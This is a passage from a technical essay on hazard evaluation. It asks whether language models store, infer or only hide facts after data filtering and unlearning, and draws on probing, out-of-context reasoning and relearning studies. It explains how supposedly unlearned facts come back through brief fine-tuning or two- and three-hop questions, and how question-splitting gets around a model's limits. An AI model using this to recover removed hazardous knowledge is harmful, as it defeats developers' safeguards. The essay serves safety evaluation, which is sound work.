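The score can be external or internal. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to text, such as the probability that it writes the answer or the probability that it says "correct" when asked to judge the answer. An internal score can use any of the model's intermediate computations. If an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external one, the model has what the researchers call hidden knowledge.

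They illustrate this with the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", which is harder than it looks. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers (Volvo and Volvo Buses) and four wrong ones (BMW, BMW Group, BMW engines and Stellantis), which makes eight pairs. This is how Google's Gemma 2 9B ranked them:

| Score | Ranking, best first (right answers in bold) | Pairs won | K |
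|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW, **Volvo**, BMW Group, Stellantis, BMW engines, **Volvo Buses** | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| Probability of judging it correct | BMW Group and **Volvo Buses** (tied), BMW, **Volvo**, BMW engines, Stellantis | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe | **Volvo Buses**, **Volvo**, BMW Group, BMW engines, BMW, Stellantis | 8 of 8 | 1 |

In the first row, Volvo beats three of the wrong answers and Volvo Buses beats none. In the second row, Volvo beats two and Volvo Buses beats three. Volvo Buses also ties with one, but ties don't count. Gemma gave BMW a 76% probability and Volvo about 1%, so anyone asking the question would nearly always have got the wrong company.

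The full experiment covered about 1,700 questions, all about who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which label a musician recorded for. The probe beat the best external score for all three models and all four kinds of question, by 40% on average, which would take K from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap ranged from 14% for Meta's Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. Llama's gap was smaller mainly because it was good at judging answers when shown them. In every comparison, the model's judgment of an answer was a better external score than its probability of writing that answer.

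In the 9% of questions where the probe's top-ranked answer was one the model had never produced, Gekhman and colleagues had added that answer to the list by hand. The figure is 7.2% under a stricter count, which includes only questions where no version of the correct answer had appeared and the model gave it a probability below 1%.

### Does the probe find the fact?

A probe can give misleading results if the knowledge is in the probe rather than the model, or if the probe detects something in the model's activity that merely tends to accompany right answers.

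The information the probe used must have come from the model, which answers the first worry. The probe is a linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions that didn't overlap with the test, so it couldn't have learned from them who makes the Volvo B58.

It's much less clear what information the probe used. A probe might learn the probability the model assigns to each answer, or whether the question is familiar to the model. Gekhman and colleagues designed their training to avoid both. They mostly used questions the model could already answer, and paired its right answer with a wrong one it had also produced. The probe then had to tell apart two answers to the same question, so recognizing an easy question wouldn't help. They explain why other training methods might go wrong, but say they didn't check whether those problems would occur in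 their experiment.

When the probe ranks a never-produced answer first, probability can't be the reason, because the model gave that answer a very low probability. But the probe could be responding to how real a name looks. Each true answer came from a database of real people, companies and record labels, while the wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, some of which may have been garbled or invented names. A probe that had learned to prefer real-looking names would put the true answer first whatever the question was. Gekhman and colleagues added only the true answer by hand. The obvious control would be to add some real but wrong names too, and see whether the probe ranks them lower.

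The Volvo example has a similar weakness. Products often carry their maker's name, so a probe could have done well by favouring answers that share a word with the question. The probe also gave Volvo Buses a 46.5% chance of being correct and Volvo only 8%. It ranked them correctly, but a 50% cutoff would have rejected both.

I think the 40% gap is solid evidence that these models contain more information about right answers than their answers show. The 9% figure is weaker evidence that they contain complete facts that don't appear in their answers, because a rough association between B58 and buses might be enough to get all eight pairs right. For a hazard check, even a rough association counts against a claim that the weights contain nothing on the subject.

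A probe that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained more than 2,000 probes to separate true statements from false ones across four model families and four datasets. The probes got worse as the wording of the statements moved away from the kind of text the models had trained on, and this happened with every probing method tested. So a probe may miss a stored fact because of how the statement is worded, much as a question can.

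A probe also needs candidate answers. An evaluator can supply the right one, but someone trying to learn a fact from the model cannot. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers a model had produced, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the true answer to the list. Much of what the probe can detect is therefore of little use to someone who does not already have an idea of the answer, unless they find another way to get it from the model.

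### From Wikipedia to technical material

Almost everything in this section concerns facts of the sort Wikipedia records. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to prioritize it in training, and they warn that their findings may not hold for other text. They took their facts from the opening paragraphs of articles, and even the least-viewed fifth of their pages covers subjects that someone thought worth an encyclopedia article. A detail that appears once, in the methods section of an old journal article, is much rarer than these facts.

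The 95–98% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to specialist hazards. A strong model may store facts from the most obscure technical papers roughly as poorly as a small model stores facts from Wikipedia. Gemma 3 4B stored less than half of the facts, and its storage fell much more from popular facts to rare ones than that of the strongest models.

The tendency for recall to fail before storage seems more likely to carry over. It appeared in all the strongest models, and it fits the experiments in which small models memorised a person's only biography almost perfectly but couldn't answer questions about it. If it does carry over, a model's failure to answer is hardest to interpret for specialist material, because the rarer the material, the more likely it is that the model never stored it, and also that the model stored it but can't recall it.

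WikiProfile also accepts only facts with a single short answer, such as a name or a date, whereas practical knowledge of how to do something usually includes quantities, the order of steps and what to do when a step goes wrong. A model could store some of these parts and not others, and a score based on short answers is weak evidence of whether it could put them together.

Developers could measure this themselves. Calderon and colleagues built their pipeline so that others could run it on different collections of text, and they put the cost of a full profile of one frontier model at about $500. A developer who has filtered its training data is especially well placed to do this, because it can take the passages for the storage questions from the documents it removed. If the model completes those passages correctly with thinking off, the filter has probably missed other copies of the same information.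 A model that fails to complete them may still have learned the facts from a differently worded text.

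## What can a model work out that no document told it?

Even if a developer removed every text that states a hazardous fact, a model might still infer it from the remaining texts. It could draw the conclusion during training, so that the fact is stored in its weights. It could combine separate facts while answering, without writing down any steps. Or it could work the fact out in a written chain of thought. Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model draws a conclusion from facts it met only in training, not in its context. Chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't count, because the model writes the facts into its context.

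### A city known only by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models draw such conclusions during training. They were concerned that a developer could delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data but leave evidence for it scattered across other documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. Their main experiment used a city's identity in place of the dangerous fact and its distances from other cities in place of the scattered evidence.

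Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples such as the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney, 16,900 km. No example said that City 50337 was Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't guess from near neighbours, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that they wouldn't match figures the model had memorised. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They ran the training ten times, each with 25,225 examples, or about 5,000 per city.

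When asked which city a code number stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had worked out to answer a question about food, which no training example mentioned. When asked to pick a typical food of the city from a list whose other foods came from neighbouring countries, they gave the right food a probability of 57%.

A model might say "Paris" to any question about a mysterious city. For most of their tests, Treutlein and colleagues therefore used a baseline that measured how often the models gave the same answer when the question was about a different unknown. The models beat their baselines on this task and on four others:

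| Task | What the training examples contained | How well the models stated what lay behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of biased coins | The probabilities they gave separated a 70% coin from an 80% coin in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 training runs |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions | Wrote correct definitions for most simple functions, but struggled with more complex ones |
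| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two functions, with no names to tell them apart | Poorly, though better than the baseline, when asked to pick the two functions from five |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Gave the right hidden values a probability of 80% on average |

In the functions task, the models could also work backwards from output to input, which they had never done in training. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse didn't apply because a simple function is not an arbitrary link between two names, and because the models already knew how to invert functions.

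To find out when the models drew these conclusions, the researchers gave an unmodified GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training examples in its context and didn't let it write a chain of thought. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. If a model can't work out the city with the distances in its context, it is unlikely to do so by recalling them while it answers, so the fine-tuned models had probably reached the conclusion during training. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the fine-tuned models had seen many more examples and the researchers didn't try to improve the prompts.

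After such training, the model has stored the fact that "City 50337 is Paris", even though no document stated it. So a developer who searches the training data for a hazardous fact and finds nothing has not fully shown that the weights lack it.

This result may not carry over to a hazardous fact that a developer has removed. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris, including where it is, and only had to attach a new label to it. With a removed fact, the model has nothing stored to attach a label to. GPT-3.5 also had unusually plentiful evidence, with 5,000 measurements that all pointed to one place. Treutlein and colleagues thought that 2024 models were unlikely to do anything similar with a real hazard, because it would take much more complex reasoning. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so the ability may grow with scale.

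### When training leaves facts unjoined

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) reported a much weaker result in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, such as that BlissfulHarbor was born in 2010 and that XenoGlimmer was born in the same year as BlissfulHarbor, then asked for XenoGlimmer's birth year. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights answered such questions correctly 5% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among 20 possible years. Results for five other ways of combining two facts were also close to chance, and putting the two facts side by side in the training text barely helped. With both facts in the prompt, the model scored between 85% and 100%.

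The two studies probably got different results because inferring the missing fact improved the model's training predictions in only one of them. A model that places City 50337 where Paris is will predict thousands of distances better, so training pushes it towards that conclusion. But a model can memorise BlissfulHarbor's birth year, and that XenoGlimmer was born in the same year, without working out when XenoGlimmer was born, and training doesn't penalise the omission. If this is right, models are most likely to infer a missing fact during training when it would help predict a lot of other text.

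Results from 2025 fit this pattern fairly well. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can describe its code as insecure. Another model, trained to give 19th-century names for birds, began to behave as if it were in the 19th century on other topics too. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes similar models that were trained to take risky options and described themselves as risky. In each case, a single trait accounts for all the training examples.

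A harder test gave mixed results. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then put sample replies in the context, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name. GPT-4o could identify itself as Pangolin but struggled with the others, and seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to give Axolotl's name. The smaller GPT-4o mini struggled with all three.

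None of these experiments tested whether a model could infer a missing scientific fact from ordinary pre-training text, which is the case that matters for data filtering. They show that models can make inferences during training, but they don't give a rate that a developer could use.

### Joining two facts in a single answer

Answering a two-hop question requires joining two separate facts. For example, "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that he married Yoko Ono. A model that answers correctly without writing out intermediate steps may have joined the two facts, or it may have been trained on a document that mentioned the song and Ono together.

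Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) removed that ambiguity by using invented people in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", to teach the models how to join facts. They then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 pairs.

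The models had learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, and two of them gave the right city about the same probability as a city picked at random from the other answers.

A language model passes text through its layers in a fixed order. If it stores Russ's marriage in a later layer than Hay's birthplace, it retrieves Hay's name only after the layer where it could have looked up her birthplace. Balesni and colleagues point out that about half the pairs of facts should be in the right order by chance, so this problem alone would leave accuracy at around 50%. They tried forcing Llama 3 to store the marriages in earlier layers than the birthplaces, and accuracy stayed near chance. Training the model to represent Hay internally as it read "Russ's spouse" didn't help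 either.

But the models could join facts that had appeared in the same training document or were together in the prompt, and they could sometimes join an invented fact to a real one. For example, Llama 3 might be taught that Scala is the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, and then be asked who created her favourite language. It answered such questions correctly about 20% of the time. This figure understates its ability to join facts, because it could recall only about 65% of the real facts that the questions relied on. No training document could have linked Nadia to the creator of Scala, so the model must have joined the facts itself.

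Recent models do considerably better on real facts, at least over short chains. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, took chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and tested open models with reasoning switched off. One of their two-hop questions asks for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. They used a chain only if the model could answer a separate question about every fact in it. These are the results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models:

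| Where the facts were | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Six hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights only | 37–64% | Not stated | 12% or less | 2–6% |
| In the prompt, under invented names | 100% | 94% or more | 81% for Kimi | 4–29% |

Some of the two-hop successes may still come from documents that contain the whole answer. Detkov and colleagues discarded chains with a direct link in Wikidata between, say, *Jaws* and its director's birth year, but many web pages could mention both.

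These results complicate Calderon and colleagues' storage tests, which switched thinking off to prevent inference. A model that joins two facts in up to 64% of cases without writing out any reasoning can still infer some answers in these tests. A correct answer is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the model stores the fact.

A model's inability to join two facts in one go offers little protection against misuse, because it stops only people who can't see how to split the question. Someone who wants the birth year of the director of *Jaws* can ask who directed the film and then ask when Steven Spielberg was born.

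### Why knowing both facts isn't enough

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why a model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. They trained small models from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-hop examples, which combine two facts. They kept 5% of the facts out of the two-hop examples, so those facts appeared in training only on their own. After long training, the models could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact in the chain had appeared in other two-hop examples, but otherwise they stayed near chance however long training continued.

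By the fifth of its eight layers, the model had usually worked out the middle of the chain (Hay, in the earlier example). The upper layers then had to look up a fact about Hay, which they had often never learned to do. When a model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to turn it into a word. So the model could use what it had learned about Hay's birthplace when someone typed her name, but not when it had to work out the name first.

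Zhang and colleagues then built a looped model, which runs the same layers twice, so the layers that look up the first fact also look up the second. It correctly answered 84–97% of the questions that the earlier model had got wrong. When they trained the same design on real facts in ordinary English, it correctly answered 66–79% of similar questions.

Looping alone wasn't enough in a second study. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, gave their models far fewer two-hop examples per fact. Neither an ordinary model nor a looped one correctly answered more than 1.2% of questions whose middle item had never been a middle item in training. Two of their three new designs got almost all of them right. Before the second pass begins, these designs convert the middle item back into the form that an input word takes.

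Those near-perfect scores came from models trained to predict only the answer to each question. Real language models learn to predict every word, and with that training the best design peaked at 78% on average, then got worse as training continued. So a better design could make models much better at joining facts silently, but the next commercial model won't necessarily have this ability.

Models don't automatically learn to combine facts in their prompt, either. In Part 4.2 of the series that Allen-Zhu and Li began, Allen-Zhu trained models of up to 8 billion weights and tested them before any fine-tuning. Each prompt contained the birth years of three people, statements that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and a question that required combining two of these facts. Guessing would score 33%. The best models scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over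 guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of reasoning early in pre-training. A developer who follows this advice could make many more facts derivable without adding any new facts about a hazard.

### What writing the steps down changes

A chain of thought does in words what Zhang and Chen's designs do internally. When the model writes "Russ is married to Hay", the name Hay becomes part of the context, just as if the user had typed it. The model can then answer "Where was Hay born?" as an ordinary question about one fact. Each further step works the same way, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of the chain.

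This works only if the model can retrieve each fact it needs. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 to write out what it knew before answering. When the question was whether two people shared a birth year, it recalled both years and was right 93.5% of the time. When it was given one person and had to name another born in the same year, it never named the right person, and its final answers stayed close to chance. They attribute this to the reversal curse. Writing more doesn't help a model that can't get from one fact to the next, although a user who suspects the missing link can supply it.

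Even a little written reasoning helps on other kinds of question. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), GPT-5.4 averaged 81.2% accuracy with reasoning off and 87.9% at its low reasoning setting, where it wrote about 130 tokens of reasoning per question. At the high setting, it wrote nearly four times as much and averaged 89.5%. Some of the gain may come from better recall, as in the last section, rather than from joining facts.

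### How errors build up over a long chain

Suppose each step in a chain is right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the result. The chance of getting all n steps right is then pⁿ.

| Chance that each step is right | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
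| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

A model that looks reliable on single steps can be nearly useless over fifty. For a hazard check, it is more important that a small gain in reliability per step lets a model complete much longer chains. A model that is 95% reliable per step can complete chains of up to 13 steps at least half the time, and at 99% this rises to 68 steps.

Checking changes the odds even more. A chain of ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds only 11% of the time. If the model can recognise a wrong step immediately and try each step up to three times, each step's chance of success rises to 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and the whole chain's rises to 92%. If the model finds out only at the end that something went wrong, it has to start again from the beginning, and three complete attempts give it a 29% chance. If a check after each step catches only half the errors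 but never rejects a correct step, three tries per step give about a 30% chance.

Retries without a check produce several different answers, and the user has no way to choose among them. Retries also do little good when errors aren't independent, as when a model has learned a false fact and will probably repeat it on every try.

Accuracy can fall faster than the formula predicts. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as agents, which carry out a task over several steps, on questions labelled by the number of hops. In the easier version, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered all the two-hop questions, 92.6% with three hops, 76.5% with four and 66.7% with five. If p were the same throughout, the three-hop score would imply about 97.5% per step, and the five-hop score should be 88%. The longer questions probably had harder steps as well as more of them. These scores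 are rough because each comes from between 21 and 51 answers. When the evidence was buried, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 91.7% at two hops to 38.1% at five.

The formula also fails for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Detkov and colleagues' models knew every fact in the two-hop questions, so multiplying the chances of knowing each fact would predict a score near 100%, but the models scored 37–64%. Most of their errors came from failing to combine the facts, which the formula assumes a model can always do.

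### Degrees of derivability

Whether a model can derive a fact depends first on which premises it has. In the first section's bleach example, the model could still infer the missing warning from school chemistry. If the developer had removed the chemistry too, even a perfect reasoner would have lacked the premises to infer it. Some premises can come only from measurement. A model might infer that bleach gets weaker in storage, but it would need test results to know how quickly a particular brand weakens.

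Removing premises also removes useful knowledge, because the same chemistry helps people clean swimming pools. A developer will usually remove some premises and leave others, so the model needs more steps to reach the answer but can still get there. How much protection that gives depends on how reliable the model is at each step and whether anyone, including the user, can spot its mistakes. A chemist who notices a wrong step and asks the model to redo it may reach an answer that a beginner with the same model and number of attempts never would.

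As models improve, a developer could filter its data the same way for two successive models and find that only the newer one can work out the missing fact. The developer would therefore have to repeat its derivation tests for every release.

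## Does unlearning erase a fact or only block its recall?

Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the hazardous fact, and usually aims to make it behave as if it had never trained on certain material, called the forget set. The retain set is everything the model should keep. Ideally, researchers would compare the unlearned model with one trained from scratch on the retain set alone, but a survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), calls such retraining infeasible for modern language models. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, which can fail to distinguish an erased fact from one the model still stores but no longer states.

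### Why the two outcomes look alike

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make a text more probable, and gradient ascent adjusts them to make the forget set less probable. To protect the rest of the model, developers often combine it with ordinary training on the retain set. The combined method, called gradient difference, minimises

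L = −L(forget) + α × L(retain)

where each L on the right measures how badly the model predicts that set, and α sets how much weight the developer gives to keeping the rest. Other methods train the model on wrong answers, or disturb its internal activity when it reads text on the forbidden subject. The best-known method of the second sort is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning.

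These unlearning methods don't require finding where the weights store a fact. They train the model to change its output or internal activity, which can happen either by destroying the information or by blocking its recall. In both cases, the model answers incorrectly in a closed-book test, where it relies on its weights alone.

In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve methods for making a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights forget real people such as Stephen King. One method works only through the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so the model still stores every fact. Yet this method reduced the model's accuracy on direct questions from 98.6% to 14.7%, and only one other method reduced it further. A low score on direct questions is therefore not evidence that a method has removed anything from the weights.

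Sometimes a model still states the fact after unlearning. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives the example of a model that was supposed to forget which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and the word overlap between that answer and the model's reply fell from 1.00 to 0.20, but the reply still contained the word "English".

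Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949 instead, and the training data had said so. If unlearning erases the date, the final weights should come out the same in both cases, apart from the random variation of training. In symbols,

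I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the true answer, θ is the weights after training, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess, such as 1948 rather than 1949. Nobody can train a large model on two versions of history to check it, so Deeb and Roger looked for a test that approximates it.

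### The relearning test

In a relearning test, an evaluator briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model to see whether the missing knowledge returns faster than the model could have learned it afresh. Deciding what counts as fast is difficult. Recovering accuracy after 50 training steps might be quick for a new fact or slow for a hidden one. Some developers also use methods designed to slow fine-tuning, which could make hidden facts look erased. And if the evaluator trains the model on the facts being tested, the model may learn them again.

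Deeb and Roger avoid this last problem by fine-tuning the model on four fifths of the removed facts and testing it on the remaining fifth. If unlearning has given the model a general tendency not to answer such questions, training it to answer some should bring back the others. If unlearning has erased the facts, learning the year of one event won't help the model give the year of another.

Fine-tuning a model on some of the removed facts can test whether it still stores the others, but only if the facts are independent. Suppose the removed facts included both "never mix bleach with ammonia" and "bleach and ammonia give off a toxic gas". Fine-tuning on one would teach the model most of the other, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model had still stored it.

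Deeb and Roger mainly used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and three sets of facts from its pre-training: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions grouped into subjects with little in common, and questions related to hazardous science, with overlaps removed. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions to retrain on 628 facts and test on 157, because a model that has lost a fact should have lost it in every format. They set the strength of each unlearning method so that accuracy on the retained material fell by no more than 5%.

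They then divided the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. On all three sets, this ratio was at least 88% for gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Retraining still brought back most of the dates even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on retained material to 25%.

The 88% figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 60%, for instance, 88% of that would be about 53%, and the unlearned model would still have recovered most of the original's lead over guessing, about 79%.

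Facts added by fine-tuning gave a different result. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on invented names with random birth years, then tried to remove those facts. The recovery figure stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to undo, though they tested only one such dataset. Many unlearning experiments use invented facts added this way, and their success may not carry over to hazardous knowledge that a model learned in pre-training.

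A test might also find nothing because it is weak, so Deeb and Roger tried theirs on facts they knew were present. They trained the birthdays into the first half of the model's layers, then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on those birthdays but was still 82% on the others. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%. The test can therefore find facts whose recall is blocked, even when the model can still recall others like them. Deeb and Roger concede that it might still miss facts if each one were hidden in a different place, and that it can't cover skills such as coding, which don't divide into independent pieces.

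### Damage that wears off

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, studied what happens when a developer makes a model unlearn many batches of material in a row. They classified the result by whether the damage spreads to the retain set and whether relearning repairs it. The table shows accuracy for Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, on scientific abstracts and program code. Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

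| Unlearning method and relearning data | Forget set: unlearned, then relearned | Retain set: unlearned, then relearned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent in small steps; relearned on the forget set | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent in large steps; relearned on the forget set | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| Changes to selected weights; relearned on part of the retain set | 37.8% → 46.9% | 55.9% → 58.3% |
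| Changes to selected weights; relearned on unrelated text | 27.8% → 31.5% | 51.4% → 53.5% |

After gradient ascent, both models looked ruined, but one of them recovered almost completely. Its score of 80.0% on the forget set is weak evidence by itself, since the model had just relearned that text. The retain set is better evidence because the model relearned none of that text. Its score there still rose from 6.2% to 65.0%, so most of the information it needed for that set must have survived gradient ascent.

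The researchers could also predict, without any retraining, which model would recover. They measured how far each model's internal activity on the forget set had moved from the original model's. The average distance was about 133 for the model that never recovered and about 12 for the one that did.

The two runs that changed only selected weights come closest to what a developer would want, because performance on the forget set stayed low and other performance fell less. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting only "seemingly irreversible". They had kept the forget set out of the relearning data, and in their main experiments a tenth of it was enough to restore performance. The method also lowered performance on the retain set by 10 to 14 points, which is a large loss for removing one subject.

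### Recovered or newly taught?

Knowledge that appears after fine-tuning may have come from the fine-tuning itself. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested this with TOFU, a widely used benchmark about 200 invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, a small model that was released before TOFU existed and so had no training data about these authors. After they fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about the authors, its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly.

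Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to spurious correlations in the benchmark. The model might, for instance, have learned what right answers tend to look like. There were ten questions per author, so the model may also have been tested on authors it had just seen in other questions, unless the researchers kept each author's questions together. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily have mistaken it for hidden knowledge.

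Two evaluators could also run the same relearning test and disagree about whether a fact had come back, because they scored the answers differently. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models and scored the same multiple-choice questions in two ways. When they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, accuracy tended to return to its level before unlearning. When they compared those of the written answers, it often didn't. They conclude that current evaluations can both overstate and understate how well unlearning works, and recommend that evaluators introduce as little new information as possible and test the model in the ways people will use it.

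The control that separates recovery from teaching is a model that never saw the material. An evaluator gives the same fine-tuning to the original model, the unlearned model and this never-trained model, then calculates

R = (unlearned − never-trained) / (original − never-trained)

from their accuracies on the held-out facts. If R is near 0, the unlearned model is no better off than one that never learned the facts, and if R is near 1, unlearning has hidden nearly all of them. Suppose the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one 71%. If the never-trained model scores 31%, R is 82%. If it scores 60%, because the fine-tuning gave away a lot, R is only 55%.

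Deeb and Roger ran this control on their dataset of birthdays. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning itself taught it very little. The models unlearned by gradient difference and by training on wrong answers scored similarly, below 35%. This is about the strongest evidence of erasure in any of these experiments, but it concerns facts the model had only just learned.

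For facts from pre-training, the control is much harder to get, because no capable model exists that has never read about the twentieth century. The 88% figure therefore depends on the argument that the facts are independent. That argument seems sound, because fine-tuning on some birthdays taught the model almost nothing about others, and fine-tuning on dates or exam subjects would have had to teach far more to explain the recovery. Feng and colleagues' objection is a good reason to distrust the exact percentage, but probably not the conclusion that these methods left most of the information in place.

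A developer could build the missing control by training two models, one on the full data and one without the hazardous material. Without such a pair, a developer can show that unlearning failed but can't easily show that it worked. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), another survey, still lists guarantees of forgetting among the field's open problems.

### Facts that survive through other facts

A perfectly removed fact may still be derivable from what remains, like the tiger in Shumailov and colleagues' example. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, measured how much this weakens unlearning in real models. They picked 200 facts that each of two models was confident about and unlearned them with five methods. They then asked the models about related facts, following chains of up to three links. A stronger model, o4-mini, rated from 0 to 5 how well the facts the models still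 affirmed supported the unlearned one. On 50 test cases, its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students.

Counting related facts usually lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20%, and in more than half of the settings by over 30%. Some of the largest drops mean little because there was hardly any unlearning to begin with. One method's score on Llama 3 fell 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007, on a scale where 1 is complete success. The more successful methods are more informative. One method's score on Qwen2.5 fell from 0.702 to 0.534, and it left about 85% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. Another, on Llama 3, scored 0.904 even with related facts counted, but it left only 17.5% of the answers about neighbouring facts unchanged, so it had removed surrounding knowledge along with the target.

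The rating model was given the removed fact, which makes inference easier. In one case, that fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The unlearned model still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. These clues would help someone who already suspected the answer, but someone without a guess might not connect them. The study therefore probably measures how well a user could confirm a guess rather than how easily they could discover the fact.

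Shah and colleagues put the indirect questions to the unlearned model itself. For example, "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" is a two-hop version of the direct question "Who wrote *The Shining*?"

| Accuracy | Direct | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.6% | 97.2% | 84.1% |
| After unlearning, average of twelve methods | 20.1% | 27.0% | 33.9% |
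| Share of accuracy that survived | 20% | 28% | 40% |

Before unlearning, the model did worse on longer chains, as in the last section, but afterwards it did better on them. Replacing the names in the middle of a two-hop question with aliases raised accuracy by another 2.4 points, and prompting the model to work step by step made almost no difference.

To explain this, Shah and colleagues examined the model's layers. For a direct question, the name Stephen King usually emerged in the middle layers. For a two-hop question, *The Shining* emerged in layers 1 to 11 and King only in layers 12 to 32. They suggest that unlearning disrupts the route that direct questions use but misses the later route that two-hop questions use. This fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues, discussed in the last section, that a model has to learn separately to look up a fact in its upper layers. A model that has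 learned this may hold the fact in two places, and a developer who unlearns with direct questions could miss one of them.

A simpler possibility is that the model may have learned the link between Jack Torrance and Stephen King as a separate fact, since many web pages mention them together. Either way, a developer who tests only direct questions will overestimate what unlearning has removed. The method is harder to apply to specialist hazards, though. Shah and colleagues built their questions from what the model could say about each subject before unlearning, and they warn that models often give inconsistent answers on expert topics.

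### How the model learned the fact

Developers usually look for better ways to remove facts from a model that is already trained. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) instead varied the text from which models learned. They fine-tuned several small open models on facts about invented people and then tried to remove some of those facts. They scored each attempt on how selectively it removed the unwanted facts, with 0.5 meaning that wanted and unwanted facts disappeared at the same rate.

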